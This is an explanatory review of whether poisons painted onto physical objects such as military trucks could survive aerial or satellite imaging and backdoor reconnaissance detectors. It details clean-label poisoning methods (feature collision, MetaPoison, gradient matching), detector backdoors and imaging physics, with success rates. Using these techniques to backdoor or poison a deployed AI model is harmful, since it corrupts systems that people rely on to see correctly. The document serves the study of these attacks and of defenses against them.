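# Whether data poisons built into physical objects survive aerial and satellite imaging

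## What does it mean to poison a reconnaissance model through the scene it photographs?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker slips in altered examples, and the trained model makes errors it would not otherwise make. Most research concerns image classifiers trained on photographs from the internet, where anybody can upload a file. Reconnaissance models find vehicles, aircraft or buildings in pictures from drones and satellites. Their builders often take or buy the pictures themselves and keep them on guarded computers, but they do not control what the pictures show. If an army trains a model on photographs of its opponent's trucks, the opponent decides what those trucks look like, and might in principle paint them so that even unaltered photographs would poison the model.

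### How a detector for overhead images comes about

A detector is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class name, such as "truck", and in many designs an objectness score, which is the network's confidence that the box contains some object. To build a detector, a team collects images, and people or software label them by drawing a box around every object and naming it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until the output agrees with the labels. Hardly any team starts from random weights. Teams usually fine-tune, which means they take a network already trained on a large general collection of images and continue training it on a smaller set of overhead images.

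*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one such detector. The team took a version of YOLOv3, a widely used network, pretrained on Microsoft's COCO collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on Cars Overhead With Context, a public set of labeled cars seen from above. They used 20,306 images for training and 5,078 for testing, each 256 pixels square. The detector's average precision, a score that penalizes both missed cars and false alarms, was 0.50, about what YOLOv3 achieves on everyday photographs. The team later labeled its own drone pictures using a common combination of software and human checking, in which it ran the new detector over them, kept every box with an objectness score of at least 0.5, and removed the false alarms by hand.

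Pictures of military vehicles are scarcer. For *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organization TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 images from public internet sources and fine-tuned two pretrained detectors on them. The images contain 2,438 labeled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. The researchers consider working without pretrained models or open datasets extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

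Small training sets help a poisoner. Studies of poisoning usually let the attacker alter one percent of the training images or less. One percent is about 200 images in the car set, but only about 15 in a set the size of TNO's. A drone circling a few parked trucks could take 15 photographs in minutes, though the builders might not keep 15 near-identical frames.

### One truck, several attacks

Suppose that a drone photographs a truck from above, and that the drone's operators have a detector, or are about to train one.

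An evasion attack targets a detector that already exists. For example, a truck's owner can lay a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, on the roof so that the detector fails to report the truck in a drone's photograph. The attack doesn't change the detector, which can find the truck again once the owner removes the patch. Du and colleagues printed patches for real cars and lowered one car's objectness score from 0.914 to 0.288, although *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that such patches were "rather brittle" in the physical world.

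A photograph of a painted truck can poison a reconnaissance model when the operators add it to their training images and fine-tune a detector on them. Together with others like it, the photograph shifts the detector's weights, causing an error on some other picture. The detector may get worse at everything, but Liezenga and colleagues point out that thorough testing would expose a detector that fails completely on a whole class. A poisoner who wants to escape notice therefore aims for a narrower error. In targeted poisoning, the poisoner wants the detector to misidentify one particular object, for example by taking a missile launcher for a truck. The launcher itself needs no paint, which is why Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, presented the method as an option for attackers who cannot alter the model's inputs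 once it is in use.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that teaches a model a hidden rule, which is set off by a pattern or object called the trigger. The painted trucks in the training images teach the detector to make some error whenever it sees the paint. It still reports trucks without the paint correctly, so tests on ordinary pictures don't reveal the backdoor. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. That is hard for an attacker who works through files, but easier for a truck's owner, who chooses its paint for both the training flight and the mission.

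In the older, simpler kind of backdoor, the attacker also changes the labels. Liezenga and colleagues tested this on their military images by pasting a small colorful patch into a share of the training files and relabeling those images as "military truck", so that the model would later mistake any vehicle with the patch for one. With 20 percent of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model makes the error the attacker wanted, never exceeded 10 percent. With 40 percent poisoned, it reached 52.2 percent at best, but the detector's score on clean images dropped from 94.2 to 71.5, which any tester would notice. The detectors also called unpatched vehicles military trucks about as often as patched ones, or more often, so the wrong labels may have caused much of the damage by themselves. This method worked poorly on a small military dataset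 even though the attacker could change both the files and the labels.

A clean-label poison is a training example that someone has altered so that a model trained on it makes a chosen error, even though a careful inspector would agree with its label. NIST defines the type by the attacker's lack of control over the labels of the poisoned samples. Roughly, the alteration makes the picture resemble, inside the network, something that looks different to the eye. As the network learns the picture's correct label, it also learns to apply that label, wrongly, to whatever the picture resembles inside the network.

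File-based attackers choose clean labels for stealth, since a reviewer who finds a truck labeled "car" will correct the label or discard the image. An attacker who can only paint the truck has to use a clean-label poison, because the opponent labels the images and, if competent, will label them correctly.

### What the attacker controls

The owner controls the truck's paint, its covers, what lies on its roof and, to some extent, where it parks. The opponent picks the camera, altitude, angle and hour, compresses and resizes the pictures, selects which to keep, labels them, and chooses the network and the length of training. The owner will probably never learn whether any photograph of the truck entered a training set. To design a pattern, the owner would have to work on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the network they cannot inspect, and hope that the two behave alike.

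Most poisoning research gives the attacker much more control over the image. Shafahi and colleagues describe an attacker who takes an existing image, changes its pixels by amounts too small to see, and leaves the file on the web for a data-gathering program to collect. Like the truck's owner, this attacker doesn't choose the label. But the attacker has seen the finished image, has set the value of every pixel, including the background, and can expect the file to reach the dataset nearly unchanged. The truck's owner has none of these advantages. A painted pattern looks different in every frame, so the owner has many chances to get it into the data but can't control exactly how it appears there.

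Some of the literature makes a related distinction between adding data and altering data that the defender already holds. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) states that an attacker can only add data unless they breach the defender's database, and calls the assumption that an attacker can alter stored data "perhaps less realistic". Someone who paints a truck is adding data through the defender's own camera.

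Attackers are even less likely to be able to edit the image files of military systems. Liezenga and colleagues at TNO call hidden pixel noise unrealistic there because strict security protects both the data and the imaging equipment. Analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, also thought it unlikely that an adversary could inject noise directly into a remote sensor. The TNO team suggests that an adversary might instead put physical patches on buildings or vehicles that the defender can be expected to record. It did not test this, because it added its own patches to the image files by computer.

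Defense One (2025), an American news outlet, describes Chinese military writing in which "counter-data operations" include both corrupted examples and coatings that make a vehicle look like another type to sensors. In that account, the coatings are meant to mislead whoever is watching at the time, and it describes no plan to have the opponent train on them.

### Two bodies of research that do not meet

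Poisoning research, including research on overhead images, works on image files. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) traces backdoors in satellite image classification to experiments that generated poisoned versions of images from existing datasets, including a public land-use collection. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) refined this by blending only a trigger image's coarse structure, without its sharp detail, into each scene so that a viewer would notice nothing wrong. *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (2023) still listed backdoors among the least studied attacks on overhead classifiers and noted that existing work mostly used digital patterns. Since 2019, geoLab at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, has run its *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)* on the premise that relatively little is known about how susceptible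 such models are to poisoning.

Research on physical patterns has attacked detectors only after they were trained. Du and colleagues optimized their patches against a finished detector, printed them on sheets up to 3.2 meters long, and photographed cars with them from a drone and from a tall building. They state that they did not update the detector at any point. Five years later, Woo and Lee (2026) did much the same in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, with the same network and the same two training collections. Such experiments produce the pictures that a test of physical poisoning needs, which show a real vehicle under an optimized pattern from above. The researchers measured objectness scores on these pictures but did not train on them.

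Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone designing a pattern to fool a finished detector can compute how each change in color affects the detector's score, then make the changes that lower it. A poisoner has to anticipate weights that do not exist yet, because the training run that produces them will include the poison. Having to allow for unknown light and viewing angles makes this calculation much harder.

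Cost must also play a part. Shafahi and colleagues ran their main experiment 1,099 times, each with a new target image and a new poison. This is easy when the poison is a file, but with painted vehicles every repetition would require new paint and a new flight.

The two groups also limit their attackers differently. Poisoning studies typically cap the change to each pixel, often at a few percent of the brightness range, but let it cover the whole image. Patch studies allow any printable color but restrict the area. A result under one limit is therefore weak evidence about attacks under the other. Results may not carry over even under the same limit, since the patch layout that did best in Woo and Lee's simulations was not the one that did best outdoors.

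*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, lists the "physical attack" as a type of backdoor in which sensors capture poisoning patterns from the real world. But thirteen searches in late 2026, twelve of a large preprint archive and one of the open web, found no published experiment in which anyone placed an optimized poison in a real scene, captured it from the air or from orbit, and trained a model on the result. The searches could have missed one, and a military laboratory might well not publish such work.

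*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) is one of several studies that come close to this kind of poisoning. People wore real objects as triggers in the training photographs, but the attacker set the labels and the pictures were of faces. The study also found that digitally inserted triggers could stand in for real ones during training, which may have persuaded later researchers that they could skip the physical step. That finding comes from portraits and may not hold for a truck roof photographed from 60 meters up.

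*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) does not use false labels. Its triggers are real objects such as a tennis ball or a book, but they appear only when the model is in use, and the poisons are invisible edits to files. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call poisoning against a physical object an open problem. Their target is a physical car seen from many sides, but their poisons are also pixel edits.

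This year's work still adds the poison after the scene is recorded. *DETOUR* (2026) photographs a real mug from several angles, then inserts the photographs into training images by computer. *Mirage* (2026) keeps every label correct and adds its trigger to recorded laser scans of cars.

| Work | How the pattern got into the image | Labels | Training on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Printed sheets on or around real cars, seen from above | None for the patched images | No |
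| Woo and Lee | Printed sheets on or beside real cars, seen from above | None for the patched images | No |
| *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* | Real objects that people wore | Attacker's choice | Yes |
| Liezenga and colleagues | Edited files | False | Yes |
| *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* | Edited files | True | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Edited files | True | Yes |
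| *Mirage* | Edited laser scans | True | Yes |

The closest thing to a counterexample, *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020), is older than most of these. It gives the attacker the same powers as the truck's owner. The attacker changes only the surroundings, honest people label the pictures, and the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network on them. The attacker puts billboards beside traffic lights and shows a different animal for each color of the light. The network learns to rely on the animals, so it misreads the lights once the attacker swaps the animals around. The whole experiment ran in a driving simulator, using a simulated car's camera, and the billboards showed ordinary pictures of a dog, a cat and a fish. Anyone standing at the junction could have spotted the link between animal and color, which is much cruder than an optimized pattern and quite possibly sturdier.

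## How do clean-label poisons work, and how small are the changes they rely on?

The designer of a poison looks for the changes to the images that cause the error most reliably, but can judge a change only by the network that training produces, and training is itself a search for the best weights. Mathematicians call one search nested inside another a bilevel, or two-level, problem. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, give a general version, which for a single target image comes down to

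$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x_i$ is one of the $N$ training images, and $y_i$ is its correct label.
- $\Delta_i$ is the change the attacker makes to that image, with a separate number for every color value of every pixel. $\Delta$ stands for all the changes together.
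- $F(x,\theta)$ is the network's answer to image $x$ when its weights are $\theta$.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the answer moves away from the given label.
- $x^t$ is the target, the picture the attacker wants the network to misread, and $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants it to receive.
- $\theta(\Delta)$ is the set of weights that training on the altered images produces.
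- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted changes. The attacker may alter only $P$ of the images, and no color value by more than a limit $\varepsilon$.

The right-hand part describes the victim, who trains normally on true labels. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who chooses the changes so that the trained model misclassifies the target. The target never appears in the training data.

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. An ordinary image stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range, which a casual viewer is unlikely to notice. The share of images poisoned, $P/N$, is a separate limit.

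Computing the best poison exactly would require tracing each pixel's effect through all of training, which takes about 100,000 steps even in the modest experiments in *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020). Nobody can do that for a large network, so attackers solve an easier problem and hope its solution also works for the original one.

### Feature collision

An image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, works in layers. All the layers but the last turn the picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those numbers. Two pictures with nearly the same features get the same label, even if they look nothing alike. Shafahi and colleagues made use of this in *Poison Frogs*. Suppose the attacker wants a launcher misread as a truck. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a truck, the base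 image $b$, and computes

$$p=\arg\min_x \;\|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features of picture $x$, $t$ is the photograph of the launcher and $p$ is the finished poison. The left-hand term shrinks as the poison's features approach the launcher's. The right-hand term shrinks as the poison comes to look like the original truck photograph, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The algorithm alternates between the two, adjusting the pixels to bring the features closer and then pulling them part of the way back toward the photograph.

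A labeler sees a truck in the poison image and labels it "truck", but in feature space the image sits close to the launcher. To classify the poison as a truck, the last layer has to move its boundary, which also puts the launcher on the truck side.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs. They retrained only the last layer, using 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and a single poison. The network misclassified the target in all 1,099 trials, with a median confidence of 99.6 percent in the wrong label. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5 percent. The attack still worked every time when they limited the change to 2/255 of the pixel value range, or less than 1 percent. The setup favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights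 and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always learn to label the poison correctly. Shafahi and colleagues do not expect a 100 percent success rate in general.

The attack became much harder when the researchers retrained every layer. They tested this with a small network and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. A single poisoned frog failed to make the network classify an airplane as a frog, because the early layers adjusted until the poison's features lay among those of the other frogs again, while the airplane's features stayed where they were. To prevent this, the researchers made 50 poisons from different base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, at 30 percent opacity. About 60 percent of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog then succeeded. Such an overlay can change a color value by as many as 76 steps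 out of 255, far more than 2 or 8, though it is often hard to spot in pictures this small.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) loosened the requirement that a poison's features match the target's. Its convex polytope method surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than half the time against networks whose details the attacker didn't know.

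### Looking a few steps ahead

Feature collision depends on features that hold still, and a network trained from random weights has no settled features to aim at. MetaPoison works on the two-level problem more directly but simulates only two steps of the victim's training:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1),\qquad X_p\leftarrow X_p-\gamma\nabla_{X_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

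Here $X_p$ is the set of poison images, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the victim's loss on clean and poisoned images together, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the network is from giving the target the wrong label. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction of steepest increase, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the step sizes. The attacker trains a surrogate model for two steps, checks how it then classifies the target, and works backward through both steps to find which pixel changes would have brought it closer to the wrong label.

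Poisons made for one surrogate fail on others because they fit that surrogate's weights. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, and averaged the result over all of them. After each update to the poisons, they trained every surrogate a little further. When a surrogate finished training, they restarted it from new random weights. They updated the poisons 60 times, keeping every change within 8/255 plus a slight shift in color.

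With 500 CIFAR-10 images poisoned (1 percent), between 40 and 90 percent of attacks succeeded against networks trained from scratch, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded under the same conditions. When the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network, about 25 poisons were enough for a 100 percent success rate. Huang and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing how. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the images gave a success rate just above 15 percent.

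In this usual form of the attack, painted trucks would make a launcher pass for a truck. Huang and colleagues also tried altering pictures from the target's own class to push the target out of it. The network misclassified the chosen bird in all 20 training runs and the chosen airplane in 19 of 20, but each attack altered every picture in the target's class, which is 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set.

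### Matching gradients

An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the launcher's photograph to the training set and call it a truck. Each training step would then push the weights toward that mistake. Geiping and colleagues get almost the same push out of correctly labeled pictures. Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the mislabeled target would produce, and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce under their true labels. The attacker adjusts the poisons to make

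$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

as small as possible. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

The procedure needs only one surrogate, already trained on clean data. The attacker picks $P$ training images from the class that the target should be mistaken for and gives them small random changes. At each of 250 steps, the attacker shifts, crops or flips the poisons at random, computes $\mathcal{B}$, adjusts the pixels to lower it, and trims any change that exceeds the budget. The attacker runs this eight times from different random starts and keeps the best set.

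Geiping and colleagues proved that if the two gradients keep pointing in roughly the same direction, and the training steps are small enough, then training on the poisoned images also lowers the loss on the mislabeled target. The alignment might not last, because the attacker aligns the gradients for one set of weights and the victim's training passes through many others. In their measurements, it stayed positive throughout a poisoned training run but turned negative in a clean run.

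On CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the images poisoned and a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time against ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, trained from scratch. The feature-collision formula, run through the same procedure, succeeded 1.25 percent of the time, and MetaPoison 42.5 percent. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time with 0.05 percent of the images poisoned and a budget of 8/255. Making those poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

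| Method | Limit on each color value | Share of data poisoned | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 2/255 | 1 image in 1,801 | InceptionV3, only the last layer retrained, dogs and fish | 100% |
| Feature collision with overlay | No fixed limit | 0.1% | Small network, all layers retrained, CIFAR-10 | About 60% |
| MetaPoison | 8/255 and a color shift | 1% | Several networks trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 40–90% |
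| MetaPoison | 8/255 | 0.05% | Pretrained network, fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 | 100% |
| Gradient matching | 16/255 | 1% | ResNet-18 trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | 8/255 | 0.05% | ResNet-18 trained from scratch, ImageNet | 80% |

### What happened when others changed the conditions

The rates in the table come from different networks, budgets and training recipes, which the attackers mostly chose. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt several attacks under conditions close to the original ones, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for each result.

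| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 92% | 88% |
| Victim uses standard training, with random crops and flips | 51% | 12% |
| Change limited to 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Victim fine-tunes on data unlike the pretraining data | 16% | 100% |
| Attacker designs the poisons on a different network | 4% | 16% |
| Target photograph flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

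(For convex polytope under standard training, the paper's main text gives 19 percent and its appendix gives 12 percent.) The two methods fail under different conditions, so a good result for one kind of poison isn't evidence that another will work. Both did badly when the attacker designed the poisons on the wrong network, as a truck's owner probably would. The test with a flipped photograph matters just as much here, because a drone will hardly ever record a launcher exactly as it appeared in the picture the attacker worked from. Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target as a mild stand-in for seeing the same object under new circumstances.

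They then set up a common benchmark with a budget of 8/255. In one test, the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and retrains its last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The best method, a refinement of convex polytope called bullseye polytope, succeeded 85 percent of the time when the attacker had the victim's own network and 8.5 percent when the attacker had a different one. In the other test, the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons. Gradient matching averaged 26 percent over three networks, and no other method reached 3 percent. Geiping and colleagues ran the same test and got 45 percent on ResNet-18, the network for which they had made the poisons, but only 8 percent on an older design, VGG11. When they made the poisons on all three kinds of network at once, the rate on VGG11 rose to 35 percent. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can therefore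 improve the odds by making the poisons on several networks, provided that one of them resembles the victim's.

The share of poisoned data is also a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1 percent while enlarging the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100 percent to 26 percent, while a clean-label backdoor attack's rose from 6 percent to 92 percent. We can't predict from these results what poisoning 1 percent of a collection as small as TNO's would do.

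They also doubted that attackers could plant many files in a set gathered from the web. Among the first 100 Google image results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no single source supplied more than 14. With pictures of an opponent's vehicles, however, one owner may supply nearly every example of a class. Huang and colleagues expect small, carefully chosen fine-tuning sets to be harder to poison than large ones scraped from the web. But choosing files carefully offers little protection if the altered object is what the builders want pictures of.

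The most thorough recent update makes the average itself look doubtful. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, trying to turn each into every one of the nine other classes, with 1 percent of the data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94 percent. More than half of the attacks worked every time, but 17.44 percent of them worked less than 40 percent of the time. (The average is well above the benchmark's 45 percent on the same network, but Xu and colleagues attacked a single class here and trained for 40 passes through the data rather than 200.)

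Attacks succeeded more often on images that a clean network recognized less consistently. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and counted how often they labeled each image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47.28 percent of the time on the most consistently recognized airplanes and 93.83 percent of the time on the least. The gap was wider with another network, VGG-13, at 9 to 22 percent for the most consistently recognized images and 100 percent for the least. Shafahi and colleagues had found weaker evidence of this in 2018, when attacks succeeded 70 percent of the time on airplanes that the network recognized with little confidence and 53 percent of the time on random airplanes. If the pattern holds for overhead images, the hardest vehicles to target would be those that the opponent's detector already recognizes reliably. It may not hold for small collections, since it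 broke down when Xu and colleagues tested a set with only 500 images per class. All of their figures also assume an attacker who knows the training data, the network and the training method.

### Detectors

All three methods were demonstrated on classifiers, and Liezenga and colleagues warn that such attacks may not carry over directly to detectors, which also have to find the objects. But an attacker can also target that extra task.

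In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) exploited how detectors learn to ignore background. During training, a YOLO-family detector divides each picture into cells and learns to give an objectness score near zero to every cell that holds only background. They pasted small squares of colored noise into the background of training pictures, away from every labeled object, so the boxes and class names stayed correct. The detector learned to associate the square with background, and when the researchers later put the square on an object, the detector often stopped reporting that object.

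The researchers used COCO's 118,000 training pictures. With 5 percent of them poisoned, YOLOv3 missed 92.6 percent of the objects carrying the square, and with 1 percent poisoned it missed 43.9 percent. A clean detector missed only 6.6 percent of such objects, so the square did not work merely by covering them up. The poisoned detector did almost as well as a clean one on ordinary pictures. Among detectors of other designs, Faster R-CNN missed 77 percent of the marked objects and DETR missed 50.7 percent, but only after the researchers had poisoned every training picture. The reverse attack, which makes a detector report objects that aren't there, needed fewer poisoned pictures. The researchers placed the square on every hair dryer in the collection, which poisoned 0.16 percent of the pictures. YOLOv3 then reported a hair dryer at 99.1 percent of the places where they pasted a square on empty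 background. Fine-tuning on 21,000 clean pictures did not remove either effect.

This backdoor needs no surrogate model and no pixel-by-pixel calculation, but its squares are visible to anyone who looks at the images rather than just checking the labels. Each square measured 30 by 30 pixels, and the disappearance attack used five per picture. Success rates may also be lower on military data. Liezenga and colleagues took their relabeling attack from researchers who had reached 48.5 percent on COCO and 75.7 percent on another public collection by poisoning 30 percent of the images. With the same share and the same type of detector, the attack reached at most 28.9 percent on Liezenga's military pictures.

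*TransCAB* (2022) hides its change much better but depends on the file reaching the victim unaltered. Detectors take in pictures of a fixed size, so software shrinks each photograph before training. The attacker alters the pixels that determine the shrunken version. The full-size picture then shows a street with a correctly boxed person and bicycle, while the shrunken one also contains a second, unboxed person in a particular blue T-shirt. The detector learns to ignore people in that shirt. With 20 poisoned pictures among 14,041, it missed the wearer in 90 to 94 percent of cases, averaged over 16 videos of real people. The attacker has to know the size and shrinking method the victim will use. Paint could hardly produce the same effect, because nobody can predict which pixel a given spot of paint will land on.

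### What the methods need from the image

Apart from Cheng and colleagues' squares, these attacks depend on controlling individual pixel values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), and the algorithm calculates a separate change for each. Changing one value by 8 steps has almost no effect. The attack works because thousands of small changes all push the network's internal response in the same direction, and it weakens when many of them are lost or moved.

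Geiping and colleagues measured how much changes to images during training can weaken a poison. They poisoned 1 percent of CIFAR-10, changing each color value by at most 16 on a 255-point scale. The attack succeeded every time when the victim trained on the images without altering them further. When the victim randomly shifted, cropped and flipped the images, as most builders do, the success rate fell to 32.5 percent if the attacker had not planned for these changes and was 91.25 percent if the attacker had. The attacker could plan for them because they were known in advance and could be simulated exactly, which is much harder for sunlight, haze or an unknown camera. Compression and sensor noise can also alter color values by amounts similar to the poison's limit.

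Paint could create far stronger contrasts than most of these experiments allowed, because a labeler would still call a strangely colored truck a truck. It could only change the pixels that the truck fills, though. The 8/255 limit is meant to keep a reviewer from noticing pixel edits, and some attacks need much larger changes. Feature collision succeeded 92 percent of the time without a fixed limit and 7 percent with it.

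## What happens to a painted pattern between the ground and the image file?

A truck's owner can only change how the truck reflects light. The pixel values in the image also depend on the imaging chain, which consists of the light, air, optics, sensor, processing and compression between the truck's surface and the stored image.

Suppose the owner paints light and dark gray stripes across the roof, each exactly one pixel wide in the opponent's image. With a perfect camera and no air in the way, the light stripes would appear 8 levels brighter than the roof's average on the 0-to-255 scale, and the dark ones 8 levels darker. Many digital attacks limit their pixel changes to this same amount, written as 8/255.

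### Paint

A screen can show far more colors than paint or printer ink can reproduce. Pattern designers allow for this with a non-printability score, which *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) describes as a measure of the distance between a digital pattern and its printed version. Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, used this form:

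$$\Phi=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i,j}\;\min_{c\in C}\|p_{i,j}-c\|_2$$

The pattern has $M\times N$ cells, $p_{i,j}$ is the color of one cell, and $C$ is the set of colors the designer can produce. The formula measures how far each cell's color is from the nearest color in $C$, then averages over all the cells. The design program searches for an effective pattern while keeping this average small.

To build $C$, the team measured 80 exterior paints with a spectrometer and calculated how each would appear in sunlight in the 13 color bands of Sentinel-2, a European satellite. They wanted a pattern that would make a cloud detector report clouds over a clear scene. Some satellites run such detectors on board to avoid sending down useless pictures. When the pattern could take any value, the detector correctly classified only 3 percent of the clear scenes. That share rose to 12 percent when the pattern was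 limited to mixtures of the 80 paints, and to 19 percent when it was pulled toward single, unmixed paints.

Paint therefore weakened the attack but did not stop it. However, this was an evasion attack with no cap on contrast, and the team added the pattern to the images by computer because it would have covered 2 by 2 kilometers of ground. The attack also nearly failed against a detector that used all 13 bands instead of three, which still recognized 96 percent of the clear scenes. Du and colleagues suspect that it is harder to fool a detector in 13 bands at once. Paint has a fixed reflectance in each band, so a painter who gets one band right may get another wrong.

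Even after printer colors are matched, a design still differs from its photograph. According to *Digital-to-Physical Visual Consistency Optimization for Adversarial Patch Generation in Remote Sensing Scenes* (2024), designers usually paste the pattern into a picture without adapting it to the scene's lighting and atmosphere, so the program optimizes an image that doesn't match what a camera will record.

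### Sunlight and haze

A textbook from ITC (2013), a Dutch institute for earth observation, relates the light that reaches a sensor to the surface below:

$$L=\frac{\rho E\tau}{\pi}+L_{\text{sky}}$$

$L$ is the light arriving at the sensor, and $E$ is the sunlight falling on the ground. The reflectance $\rho$ is the share of that sunlight the paint reflects, and the transmittance $\tau$ is the share of the reflected light that gets through the air. $L_{\text{sky}}$ is sunlight that the air scatters into the camera, which adds a pale haze to the picture.

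For two paints side by side, the difference in light at the sensor is

$$L_1-L_2=\frac{E\tau}{\pi}(\rho_1-\rho_2)$$

The air adds the same veil of light over dark and light stripes, so the veil cancels out of the difference between them. If a dark stripe sends up 20 units of light and a light stripe 100, and the air transmits 0.7 of that light and adds a veil of 30 units, the camera receives 44 and 100. The difference has shrunk from 80 to 56, and the light stripe is now only 2.3 times as bright as the dark one instead of five times. Software can stretch the picture's contrast to restore the difference, but this also magnifies the sensor's noise.

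Haze affects images taken from aircraft as well. *Commissions V, VI and VII (Part 5)*, a volume of papers on measuring from photographs, includes a simulation of a scanner flying at 1 kilometer on a medium hazy day. Light scattered by the haze made up a substantial part of the signal recorded over green vegetation, and it varied with the time of day and the scanner's viewing direction. A drone at 60 meters has much less air between it and the ground.

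The sunlight $E$ depends on how high the sun is. Pléiades Neo, a pair of commercial satellites that Airbus operates, passes over at about 10:30 in the morning. At 50 degrees north, a flat roof gets more than three times as much direct sun at that hour in June as in December, from the geometry alone. Image suppliers can correct for this by dividing by the cosine of the sun's angle from the vertical. USGS's *Joint Agency Commercial Imagery Evaluation (JACIE) Best Practices for Remote Sensing System* (2024) describes this step for comparing pictures from different dates. The correction assumes that a surface looks equally bright from every side, but glossy paint doesn't, and a camera that catches the sun's reflection in it may record a bright spot where the pattern was.

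### Lens and sensor

The ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera looking straight down,

$$\text{GSD}=\frac{H\,p}{f}$$

where $H$ is the camera's height, $p$ is the width of one light-sensitive cell on the sensor and $f$ is the focal length of the lens. A small drone camera might have cells 2.4 micrometers wide behind a lens with a focal length of 8.8 millimeters. From 60 meters, each pixel would then cover 1.6 centimeters. Airbus' *Pléiades Neo User Guide* (2023) gives a reference height of 630 kilometers and a $p/f$ of 0.000000476, which makes 0.30 meters.

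Each pixel covers more ground when a satellite views it at an angle. According to Airbus, the average Pléiades Neo pixel grows from 30 centimeters when the satellite looks straight down to 39 centimeters at an angle of 30 degrees and 69 centimeters at 50 degrees. Stripes that exactly fit the pixels from overhead would be too fine to show up properly at those angles.

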